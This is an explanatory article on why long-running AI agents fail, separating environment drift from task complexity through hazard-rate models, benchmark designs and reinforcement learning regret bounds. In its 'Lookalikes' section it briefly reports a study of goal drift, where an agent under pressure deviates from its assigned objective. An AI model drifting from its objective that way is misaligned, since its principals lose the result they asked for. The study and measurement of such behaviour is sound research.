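# Environment drift and task complexity as causes of failure in long-running AI agents

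## What environment drift is and why it is hard to separate from task length

Environment drift is change in an AI agent's environment that the agent did not cause. An AI agent is a language model or other learned policy that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it to finish a task. Suppose an agent is reorganising a few hundred files into new folders. It lists the directory, plans its moves and begins. Halfway through, a cloud sync program renames some of the folders, and the agent's next commands return "file not found" errors. The agent treats the errors as temporary, keeps working from the old list, and puts files in the wrong places across the workspace.

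Wang, Bai and colleagues call this case "a conceptual illustration" in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), and it should be treated only as that. They also link it to a two-week trial of live agents described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), but none of the sixteen case studies listed there involves a sync program. Sync programs do rename files, though. *Why iCloud Fails* (2026) documents a batch of 17 PDFs saved to Apple's iCloud Drive, four of which gained a random six-character prefix during syncing. A scan of the drive then found 17 more renamed files.

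### Where a change can enter

An agent repeatedly observes, decides and acts. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, points out that an agent's choices can depend on its whole history of observations but not on anything it hasn't observed. Every decision therefore relies on earlier observations, and the world may have changed since the agent made them.

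Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, take a single turn of the loop apart. They study agents that operate software through screenshots and clicks, and they mark four events: the environment changes, an observation becomes available, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. Depending on the order, a change can do four different kinds of damage:

- Missed: the relevant evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
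- Stale: a newer observation arrives before the decision is final, and the agent uses the older one anyway.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong by the time it lands.
- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

Response time alone doesn't show whether a click failed because the screen changed after the agent decided or because the agent relied on an outdated screenshot. In two of their runs, a click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed because the notification it was aimed at had disappeared. In one run, the notification disappeared after the decision was final, so delivering the click faster might have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the decision was final but after the latest screenshot, so the agent needed a newer one.

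A "stale action" is any action that was right for the state the agent observed but wrong for the state in which it takes effect. This wider term covers both Chen and Wang's stale cases and their invalidated cases.

Over a long run, the same thing happens at a larger scale. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. It may give the model a plan that the model wrote an hour earlier, based on a directory listing that is now out of date.

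### Steps and clock time

Task complexity covers the steps a task requires, how they depend on one another, and how hard each one is, assuming the environment does not change. The horizon is the minimum number of actions needed to complete the task. Wang and colleagues write it as *H\** and give the example of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on the web, which has a horizon of eight. The horizon does not depend on how many actions an agent actually takes, so a simple task still has a short horizon even if an agent takes fifty actions and fails. They measure branching separately, and count "if A holds do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" as having a depth of three.

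Duration is the clock time a run takes, and it can vary while the horizon stays the same. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), if the model receives an observation at time *t*, its action takes effect at *t* + Δ*t*, and the experimenter chooses how Δ*t* is set. Under a wall clock, Δ*t* equals the model's real thinking time. Under a paused clock it is zero, and under a token clock it depends on how much text the model generates before acting. The task is the same under all three clocks, but the amount of time the environment has to change before the action takes effect differs.

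A change counts as drift only if it is exogenous, meaning that it would have happened whatever the agent did. The agent's own effects do not count, even when the agent does not expect them. For example, a page that finishes loading after an earlier click can make a decision outdated just as an outside event can, but the agent caused that change.

### Kinds of drift

One of the four things that can change is the state of the world, as in the folder case. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built office software in which the state changes after the agent has read it. For example, a clinic session moves to another location, or an insurer's reimbursement limit changes.

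The interface can change while the task stays the same, as when a button moves across the screen or someone bumps a robot's camera. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), a test of robot arms, separates such perceptual changes from physical ones that move the target or block the path.

Rules can change too. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give the example of a directory that becomes read-only after a successful run has written to it. The user's goal can also change, as in *CALVIN-MAX*, which revises the robot's instruction and measures success against the new one. These kinds of change can overlap. Renaming a database column changes the state from the database owner's point of view, but it changes the interface for an agent that writes queries against it.

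Agents are notified of some changes and can find others only by looking again. Changes that don't alter what the agent sees are even harder to detect. For example, *GLOVE* (2026) alters a simulated shop so that "warm color" means red instead of yellow. The page looks the same, so only the outcome of a purchase reveals the change.

The timing of a change matters more for the question of task length:

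| When the change comes | What goes out of date | Does a longer run meet more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent thinks | the observation behind the pending action | yes, with thinking time |
| Between steps | plans and notes from earlier in the run | yes, with duration |
| Between sessions | memory and stored skills | no, it depends on the gap between sessions |
| Between separate runs | assumptions the agent brought from training | no |

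*LiveCraft* (2026) belongs in the top row because its game world advances at a nominal 20 ticks per second while the model thinks. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) studies change between sessions by running an agent with persistent memory through six episodes and altering the database after the third. *SoK* (2026), a review of reusable agent skills, uses "environmental drift" for this slower kind, in which tools and data formats change until a stored skill stops working. Singh and colleagues' read-only directory belongs in the bottom row because it is read-only from the start of the run, so nothing the agent has observed has gone out of date. Their experiments are about adapting to an unfamiliar world, which is related to drift during a task but distinct from it.

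Without further qualification, "environment drift" means change during a single task, the top two rows.

### Lookalikes

Goal drift shares the name. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Here the agent moves and the world need not. Their test bed is a simulated stock fund whose prices do change, but they score each run against a baseline run without competing goals or pressure. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned goal, and the agent under pressure puts in 60%, the drift score is 0.2. (A user who revises the goal is a different matter again: there the agent ought to follow.)

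An agent's beliefs, meaning the notes and summaries it acts on, can also become inaccurate when the environment has not changed. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) measures this as the share of true facts that are missing or wrong in the agent's written account at each step. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model on two tasks, and in the second task resources can become unavailable independently of the agent, which is environment drift. Only the first task, where the facts to track are the agent's progress through its own subtasks, provides evidence about beliefs in an unchanged environment. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" more narrowly, for cases in which the agent acts on an old version of a fact although the correct, updated version is already in the model's context, so observing the environment again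 would not fix the error.

Random faults, such as a request timing out or a gripper dropping a block, can occur without drift if their odds stay the same. Retrying is then often the right response, but it is often the wrong one after real drift, as in the folder case. Random faults also accumulate mostly with the number of attempts, so they are more closely tied to task complexity than to elapsed time. Researchers do not always separate these faults from drift. For example, the "environment" label that Wang and colleagues give to failed runs covers both unstable networks and altered database schemas.

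### The confound

Longer tasks usually have more steps and take more time. Let *n* be the number of steps in a run and *τ* the average clock time per step, so that the run lasts *nτ*. When one agent with one scaffold works through a benchmark, *τ* may well be about the same from task to task. Steps and time are then proportional, so a curve of success against steps has the same shape as a curve of success against time. The curve would bend downward if small errors compounded over dependent steps, but also if there were a steady chance per minute of a change in the environment. Collecting more runs from the same set-up does not help separate these causes, because steps and time remain proportional.

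In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and they treat horizon as the main variable. They add in an appendix that longer runs make the environment more likely to change between planning and execution. Both claims are plausible, but the method controls the family of tasks and not how much time passes, so it can't separate the effect of task length from that of environment drift.

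Task complexity and drift can also increase each other. Harder steps can require more thinking, which gives the environment more time to change. Drift adds steps that the original task did not have, because the agent has to find the renamed folder and redo the plan.

Agents may fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks take more steps, or because they leave more time for the environment to change. If the number of steps is the cause, keeping the environment fixed should leave the curve of success rate against task length roughly where it was. If exposure to change is the cause, keeping the environment fixed should flatten the curve, and slowing the agent down on the same task should steepen it.

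A third explanation is that drift hurts mainly because agents do not look again. If so, the same changes should do little harm once the agent sees the current state. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) offers some support, finding that in 36.3% of eligible episodes, agents gave identical assessments of their environment before and after it had changed. That figure does not show whether they failed to check or checked and failed to understand. Russell and Norvig give an insect example of each failure. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest does not notice, and goes through the motions of plugging the entrance without it. A sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, repeating this dozens of times without revising her plan.

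This third explanation seems to build on the second more than compete with it, by describing how exposure leads to failure. It cannot explain every failure, because even an agent that checks constantly will fail if the change comes after its decision is final. If the explanation is mostly right, long tasks in a changing world need more checking, which adds steps, but not necessarily faster agents.

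### What each kind of evidence can identify

Researchers can use formal models to work out what failure curves each cause would produce and whether the two could be distinguished at all, but not to find the real rates. They can also use reinforcement learning theory, the mathematics of learning from reward, to bound how much performance a learner must lose from a given amount of change, though usually under assumptions that language-model agents do not meet.

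Experiments that lengthen tasks in a static environment isolate the effect of the number of steps. Other experiments keep the task the same and vary how time passes. Chen and Wang use three conditions. In Paused, the task stops while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent sees a changing screen, but its response stays valid until it acts. In Live, the response can expire. Comparing Paused with Replay shows whether changing observations alone make the task harder, and comparing Replay with Live shows how much difficulty expiry adds. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) keeps the seeds, objectives and budgets of its games fixed and varies the clock, though the clock information shown to the agent also changes with the pace.

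A change partway through a task needs a finer comparison, because the new world may simply be harder. Pakdamansavoji runs each case three times: with no change, with the change in place when the affected instruction begins, and with the same change arriving mid-motion. The loss then splits exactly:

total effect = (early change − no change) + (mid-motion change − early change)

The first bracket is the loss caused by the changed world. The second is the net effect of timing, which combines the effects of the progress already made and the shorter time left.

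To test the third explanation, Kadu and colleagues make the same change in every condition and vary only what the agent sees before it commits: nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the source, or the current value. They state that this does not measure the effect of changing the environment compared with leaving it static. Singh and colleagues compare success in the original environment, in the altered environment, and in the altered environment when the agent is told what changed. The share of the lost success that telling the agent recovers indicates how much of the difficulty lay in identifying the change.

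Both *EnvOS* and *CALVIN-MAX* trigger the change when the agent reaches a certain point in the task, such as when the gripper comes within six centimetres of its target. This cleanly measures how much one change hurts performance, but not how many changes an agent would meet in a longer run. The second explanation depends on both numbers.

Experiments that change the environment between an agent's sessions can measure how much outdated memory harms performance, using a stable environment for comparison, but they don't examine the length of a single run. Tests on live websites include realistic change, but nobody controls how fast the sites change, and often nobody records it. Researchers can use failure labels from real or realistic runs to establish that drift was present when an agent failed, but not that the agent would have succeeded without it.

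## A simple model of failure from mistakes and from outside change

Suppose a task takes *n* steps in a row, the agent gets each one wrong with probability *e*, and a single wrong step ruins the run. If errors strike independently, the agent succeeds with probability

success = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, an agent has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error and a slightly less than 50% chance of completing 69. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this calculation as a familiar illustration and examines how a run's history affects its chance of failure.

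The formula also describes exponential decay, because (1 − *e*)^*n* equals exp(−*λn*), with *λ* = −ln(1 − *e*). Here *λ* is the hazard rate, which describes how likely a run is to fail at a given step if it has not failed already. For small *e*, *λ* is almost equal to *e*. The hazard rate is the same at every step, so a run that reaches step 80 is as likely to fail there as it was on step 1. The agent's half-life, the number of steps after which half of its runs have failed, is ln 2/*λ*.

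Real agents break both assumptions. In the runs studied in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 40.4% of software engineering steps were wrong when they followed a wrong step, against 3.0% when they followed a correct one. Some of that gap may exist because hard tasks contain more wrong steps throughout. About 30% of the runs that contained a mistake still solved the task.

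*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* allows for recovery by modelling a run as clean, contaminated or failed. An error contaminates a clean run with probability *q* per step. Each later step then repairs the damage with probability *s* or turns it into failure with probability *b*. An error therefore ends in failure with probability *b*/(*b* + *s*), and if errors are rare, the long-run hazard is roughly *qb*/(*b* + *s*) per step. With *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.25, the hazard is roughly 0.005, so an *e* of 0.005 can describe an agent that errs on 3% of its steps and repairs five errors out of six. *e* is therefore best read as the rate of errors that the agent doesn't repair.

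### The half-life argument

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that a constant hazard explains why AI agents fail more on longer tasks. The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR that plots each agent's success against the time a human needs for the same task. METR summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the hazard is constant, that horizon is the agent's half-life.

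The model predicts that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's plots and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one free parameter instead of two, and called for a formal comparison.

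Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. That is plausible, but steady outside change would also produce an exponential curve, so the curve's shape can't establish it. Ord's half-life also measures task length by the time humans take to do the task, not by the agent's number of steps or running time.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*a*)^*k*), where *a* sets the time scale and *k* determines how the hazard changes. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Twelve days later, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard model.

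How fast the hazard falls matters most for very reliable performance, where the data are weakest. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven. But Ord points out that the Weibull estimate of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. The choice of curve can also distort the 50% horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), replacing Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve then fitted best.

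### Why the curve doesn't show what happens inside a task

The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with 0.1 failures per hour, and half are hard, with one failure per hour. Average success on one-hour tasks is 64%. A constant hazard that matched this average would predict 40% success at two hours and 16% at four, but the actual averages are 48% and 34%. The hazard seems to decline because agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so most successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

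Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no Weibull or logistic curve of the kind fitted to these data, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. There is good reason to think that METR tasks that take a human equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. According to Zhao, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

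Repeated attempts can get around this problem. If the hazard is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task does (48% in the example above). If single attempts fall to that success rate before the task length doubles, the hazard is rising. Zhao found a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's first data release and for three of the five testable ones in the second. This evidence is fragile, because no leading model in the second release showed the effect clearly once Zhao kept only the tasks that humans had completed under timed conditions.

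The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a version of this assumption with a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. The model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps began a chain of 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop, about half of it due to the lists. These were arithmetic puzzles, not agent tasks, but nothing in them changed while the model worked. The error rate *e* can therefore grow with the length of a task even when the environment stays the same, so a success curve that falls faster than (1 − *e*)^*n* is not evidence of drift.

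### Adding drift

The model that follows is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are made up.

Let relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of *L* per hour during a run of *T* hours. A change is relevant if it will spoil the run unless the agent responds to it. The agent recovers from each one with probability *r*, so it survives *k* changes with probability *r*^*k*. The number of changes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *LT*, and averaging *r*^*k* over that distribution gives exp(−*L*(1 − *r*)*T*). In effect, the changes that the agent can't recover from arrive at the lower rate *L*(1 − *r*). If mistakes and changes are independent, their survival probabilities multiply:

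success = (1 − *e*)^*n* × exp(−*L*(1 − *r*)*T*)

In this example, an agent with an error rate of 0.005 works on a 100-step task. One relevant change occurs every ten hours on average (*L* = 0.1), and the agent recovers from half of these changes.

| Duration of the run | Survives its own mistakes | Survives drift | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, in a frozen world | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 61% | 90% | 55% |
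| 10 hours | 61% | 61% | 37% |
| 20 hours | 61% | 37% | 22% |

Drift contributes little to failure in the two-hour run but is the main cause in the twenty-hour run, although the task and the agent's error rate are the same. Drift and mistakes contribute equally when *λn* equals *L*(1 − *r*)*T*, which happens at about ten hours.

The formula leaves out a lot. Real changes may come in bursts, such as when a company updates all its software in one evening, and renaming a folder does no harm if the agent no longer needs it. Recovery also depends on whether the agent rechecks its environment, so *r* reflects the agent and its scaffold as much as the change.

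### Telling the two terms apart

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(success) = *λn* + *L*(1 − *r*)*T*

An experimenter can measure each term by changing one quantity and keeping the other fixed. Suppose the run still has 100 steps, but added idle time stretches it from two hours to twenty. Success falls from 55% to 22%, so its logarithm falls by 0.9 over eighteen extra hours, or 0.05 per hour. This rate is *L*(1 − *r*), since the agent's own mistakes cancel out. Idle time is better than extra thinking here because extra thinking might also change *e*.

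This comparison gives only the product of *L* and (1 − *r*). One change every twenty hours that always ruins the run has the same effect as one change an hour from which the agent recovers 95% of the time. To measure *L* and *r* separately, the experimenter has to record the changes or introduce them deliberately. The distinction matters in practice because a small increase in *r* could prevent many of the failures when changes are frequent and the agent usually recovers, whereas a rare change that no agent can survive needs a different remedy.

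To isolate the other term, the experimenter keeps the duration at ten hours and doubles the number of necessary steps to 200. Success falls from 37% to 22%, which gives *λ* = 0.005 per step, assuming the added steps are no harder than the old ones and don't make the old ones harder. Zhao's arithmetic chains suggest that this assumption can be false.

An even simpler change is to hold the environment fixed, which sets *L* to zero and raises the twenty-hour run's chance of success from 22% to 61%. The ratio of these two figures is the drift term.

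A curve of success against task length does none of these things, because steps and time grow together along it. With *τ* hours per step, the sum becomes

−ln(success) = *n* × (*λ* + *L*(1 − *r*)*τ*)

The curve shows only the total inside the brackets. In the two-hour example, *τ* is 0.02 hours and the total is about 0.006. An agent in an unchanging environment with an error rate of 0.6% per step would produce the same curve.

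The horizontal axis of published curves often shows neither *n* nor *T*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) records this human completion time separately from the number of tool calls a correct solution should need, after a pilot study in which the two diverged considerably between kinds of work. This is an improvement, but it still leaves out how long the agent's run lasts.

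The combined formula assumes that the time when drift would end a run and the time when a mistake would end it are independent. Failure logs alone can't test this assumption, even if each failed run is labelled with its cause, because they show only the earlier of the two times. If drift ends a run at hour three, for example, the log won't show the mistake that would have ended it at hour five. *Understanding competing risks*, an article on survival statistics, notes that such data can't in general show whether the two times depend on each other.

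### Why the blame may not divide

The share of failures due to drift can have more than one correct value, even when every number in the model is known. In the ten-hour run, 63% of attempts fail. Drift and mistakes are equally likely to come first, so counting failures by their first cause attributes 50% to each. But eliminating drift would only lower the failure rate to 39%, preventing about 38% of failures, since some of the runs saved from drift would later fail through a mistake. Eliminating mistakes would also prevent about 38%. The two methods give different shares even though the causes don't interact in this model.

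In practice, mistakes and outside change do interact, because recovering from a change takes steps and the agent can make a mistake on any of them. An agent in the twenty-hour run recovers from one change on average. If that recovery takes 20 extra steps at the same pace, the run grows to 120 steps and 24 hours, and the success rate drops from 22% to roughly 17%. Some of the additional failures are ordinary mistakes made during recovery.

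Speed has a similar effect. Suppose an agent halves its error rate by thinking twice as long. If the world doesn't change, its success on the 100-step task rises from 61% to 78%. In the changing world, if the run takes twenty hours instead of ten, success falls from 37% to 29%. The extra care increases success in the changing world only if the original run took less than about five hours. It would be accurate to attribute the additional failures to either drift or slowness.

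Some failures need both causes at once. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that keeps writing queries for an old database layout after someone has renamed the columns, because it never rechecks the layout. The renaming would have done no harm to an agent that looked again, and not looking would have done no harm if nobody had renamed anything. Here are some invented figures for failures per 100 runs:

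| | Agent rechecks before acting | Agent doesn't recheck |
|---|---|---|
| World stands still | 10 | 12 |
| World changes | 20 | 50 |

Of the 50 failures in the bottom right, freezing the world prevents 38 (76%), and making the agent recheck prevents 30 (60%). These shares add up to 136% because many failures are counted in both. If the two causes only added their separate effects to the background rate, there would be 10 + 2 + 10 = 22 failures, so the other 28 come from the two causes acting together.

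Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) use hypothetical cancer rates of 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to drinking. They also describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears in fowl that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will conclude that the trait is genetic, while a farmer who varies the feed of a single susceptible strain will conclude that it comes from the diet. A researcher who compares many agents on one changing website would likewise attribute failure to the agents, while one who runs a single agent on frozen and changing copies of the site would attribute it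 to the changes.

A two-by-two table can also hide an interaction. Pearce and Greenland (2022) give an example with two people that also works with two tasks. One task fails if either cause is present, and the other fails only if both are. The average failure rate is 0% with neither cause, 50% with either one alone and 100% with both. Two tasks that each responded to a different cause would give the same figures, so the effects look separate and additive.

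Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that such shares have a useful meaning only when they refer to a specific intervention. Several interventions could reduce failures from drift. Locking the records while the agent works would prevent changes to them, but would hold up everyone else who needs them. Notifying the agent of changes would not prevent them, but would raise *r* for those it learns of before it commits to an action. A faster agent would meet changes at the same hourly rate, but over fewer hours. Each intervention would prevent a different number of failures, and researchers can measure that number by experiment without first deciding which cause is to blame.

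## Planning and reinforcement learning in changing worlds

The failure model above takes as given how often relevant changes occur and how often the agent recovers from one. Theorists of planning and reinforcement learning have studied recovery for decades. They work out how much performance an agent must lose when its world changes, and how it can lose less.

### Decision processes and their rules

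Planning and reinforcement learning usually start from the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action in a given state, and the reward function scores that action. "Markov" means that both functions depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it.

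Most learning algorithms rely on the two functions staying the same. In Padakandla's nonstationary version, the functions change at certain steps, called changepoints, while the states and actions stay the same. A changepoint can occur at any step, so the definition covers changes both within and between tasks.

Nonstationarity in this sense is narrower than environment drift. Suppose a sync program has a 1% chance of renaming a folder at every step. The names change, but they are part of the state, and the rule for changing them stays the same, so the process is stationary. It would become nonstationary if the program began renaming folders more often, or if a command that used to move a file stopped working. A modeller could still make the second case stationary by adding the folder's permissions to the state. Drift can therefore badly hurt an agent's performance even when the process is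 stationary, and a theorem about nonstationary processes may not apply.

### Variation budget and dynamic regret

The variation budget, *B*, is the total amount by which rewards and transition probabilities change. For one continuing run, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, write it as

*B* = Σ max |*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ| + Σ max ‖*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ‖

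Here *r* is the reward function and *p* the transition function. Each sum is over the steps of the run, and each maximum is the largest change across all states and actions. If the reward for one action rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and later falls back to 0.2, *B* is 1, whether the reward rose in one jump or in fifty small increases.

Much of the theory instead divides time into episodes, which are separate attempts of *H* steps each. Here *H* is the length of an attempt, not the minimum number of steps the task needs. The episodic budget adds up the changes in the rules between each step of one episode and the same step of the next. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) points out that rules which differ from step to step but repeat in every episode are therefore not nonstationary. For example, a server that stops accepting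 files at step 50 of every episode adds nothing to the budget. The sum starts with the second episode, so if there is only one episode, the budget is zero whatever happens during it.

Dynamic regret measures how far an agent falls short of what was possible under the rules in force in each episode. It is the sum, over all episodes, of the value of the best policy for those rules minus the value of the policy the agent used. The best policy is chosen with knowledge of the new rules from the start. If a change makes the task harder even for that policy, both values can fall without regret rising. Dynamic regret therefore leaves out much of what Pakdamansavoji, in robot experiments, counts as loss caused by the changed world.

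### How much old data to keep

The basic trade-off is easiest to see in a bandit problem, where every episode is a single choice. The agent chooses among a few options *T* times (*T* now counts choices, not hours), and each option gives a noisy reward whose average can drift. The agent estimates each average using only its last *W* choices.

A short window leaves the agent with little data. The error in an average of *W* noisy rewards is about 1/√*W*, so over *T* choices the agent loses about *T*/√*W*. A long window leaves it with old data. When an option's average reward changes by some amount, the outdated rewards distort the estimate until they drop out of the window, which takes up to *W* choices. All the changes together therefore cost about *W* times *B*:

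loss ≈ *T*/√*W* + *WB*

The two costs are equal when *W*^(3/2) = *T*/*B*, which gives

*W* = (*T*/*B*)^(2/3) and loss ≈ 2*B*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3)

The exact minimum lies at a window 0.63 times as long, where the loss is about 5% smaller. The derivation ignores constant factors anyway, so only the way the numbers scale deserves much trust. For *T* = 10,000 they are:

| Variation budget *B* | Best window *W* | Approximate loss |
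|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1,857 | 464 |
| 1 | 464 | 928 |
| 8 | 116 | 1,857 |
| 64 | 29 | 3,713 |

Raising *B* from 1 to 8 shortens the window to a quarter of its length and doubles the loss. Reducing the change to an eighth only halves the loss, so even slow drift causes a learner substantial loss.

If the world changes at a steady rate *v* per choice, then *B* = *vT* and the formula gives a loss of 2*v*^(1/3)*T*. The loss per choice is the same whether the run has ten thousand choices or a million. In an unchanging world, the agent can use all its data, and its loss per choice falls as 1/√*T*. Steady drift stops the agent from getting better but doesn't make later choices worse than earlier ones. A longer run loses more because it contains more choices, which fits the steady hazard that the earlier model assigned to drift.

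Zhou and colleagues prove that, for decision processes in general, no method can avoid this loss in the worst case. In a simplified version of their proof, an adversary divides the run into stretches of *N* choices and picks a new best option for each stretch. That option is better than the rest by only about 1/√*N*, so little that the agent needs roughly the whole stretch to find it. The agent loses about √*N* per stretch and *T*/√*N* in total. Each of the *T*/*N* switches takes about 1/√*N* from the budget *B*, so the stretches can be as short as (*T*/*B*)^(2/3) choices. This is also the length of the best window, and the loss again grows as *B*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3).

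With *T* = 10,000 and *B* = 1, the adversary creates about 22 stretches, in each of which one option is better by less than 0.05. Changes on a computer are often much larger, as when a renamed folder makes a command fail outright. Suppose the whole budget of 1 goes into a single jump halfway through, and the agent is told at once. It can discard its old data and start again, losing about √5,000 in each half, or 141 altogether. The agent with a window loses about 928 according to the formula. The variation budget measures how much the world changed but not whether the agent was told, which can matter more.

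### From single choices to episodes

The *B*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3) growth also applies to episodes of many steps, with *T* counting the steps in all the episodes. Zhou and colleagues' own algorithm discards what it has learned and restarts after a fixed number of episodes. Its loss matches the lower bound in *B* and *T*, up to logarithmic factors, if the agent knows both the total change and how much of it falls in each stretch. If the agent knows only the total, the guarantee weakens to *B*^(1/4)*T*^(3/4). For *T* = 10,000 and *B* = 1, that is 1,000 instead of 464. Feng and colleagues use a sliding window instead of restarts and cover a much wider class of models, as long as the budget is not too large. All of these guarantees are for change from one episode to the next.

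The guarantees also get worse as episodes get longer. With *T* and *B* fixed, Zhou and colleagues' lower bound grows as *H*^(1/3), and the loss of their algorithm may grow as *H*^(4/3). Their lower bound for a world that never changes also grows, as √*H*. Longer episodes are therefore harder to learn with or without drift, and these results don't show that drift hurts long tasks more.

Forgetting everything on a schedule is crude, and *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) shows how wasteful it can be. The paper starts from RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. At the beginning and at each restart, the algorithm sets every entry to the highest possible value so that the agent tries everything. The number of restarts grows as *B*^(2/3)*T*^(1/3), the same rate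 as the number of windows when the bandit run is divided optimally.

Nonaka and colleagues change this in three ways. In a partial restart, the agent uses the variation budget to calculate the most that each true value could have changed, and raises the entry by only that amount. In a selective restart, it adjusts only entries on the path that led to a surprising result. In an adaptive restart, it compares the reward it expects with and without restarting. Suppose the agent earned 20 per window of episodes while it was first learning, later earned 100, and now earns 60. With *n* windows left, continuing should bring 60*n* and restarting 20 + 100(*n* − 1). Restarting brings more reward only if more than two windows remain, so an agent near the end of its run should keep an outdated policy even when it knows that the world has changed.

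Compared with RestartQ-UCB, these changes cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated decision processes and by 91% in a "combination lock" designed to be hard to explore. Both are small simulated worlds, and partial restarts require the agent to know the budget, which nobody is likely to know for a file system or a website. Still, the lower bound rules out this improvement in the worst case, so the results show how far ordinary cases can be from the worst case.

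In all this work, the environment is paused between episodes. Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that real environments keep changing while the agent updates its policy. In their example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box, and each policy update takes one second. If it makes ten attempts, with one update after each, it can predict the box's position well but may not have a good policy for reaching it. If it makes four attempts, with three updates in between, it learns a better policy, but for a poorly predicted position.

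Lee and colleagues measure the variation budget over the time between episodes, so an agent that trains for longer faces more change. Their method forecasts the conditions the agent will face next and chooses the training time to suit them. It outperformed four existing methods on three simulated control tasks. This is the closest the regret literature comes to separating elapsed time from the number of steps. But elapsed time matters only between episodes, since the environment's rules stay fixed during each one.

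### Why regret gives no failure share

None of these bounds gives the share of failures that drift causes when a language model agent attempts one task. Except for a lower bound by Zhou and colleagues, they describe learning over many episodes, and for a single episode the episodic budget is zero by definition. The Zhou bound applies to one continuing run, but the smallest case it covers has ten states, ten actions and 2,000 steps. Sorting 300 files into ten folders already allows 10^300 arrangements. The RestartQ-UCB guarantee grows with the cube root of the number of states, so for a task like this its limit on loss would be far larger than all the reward available.

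Even where a regret bound applies, it limits the total lost reward without separating the causes of the loss. If every task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a regret of 100 over 1,000 tasks means 100 more failures than the best policies would have had. Some of these would have happened even if the environment had never changed, while the agent was still learning the original rules.

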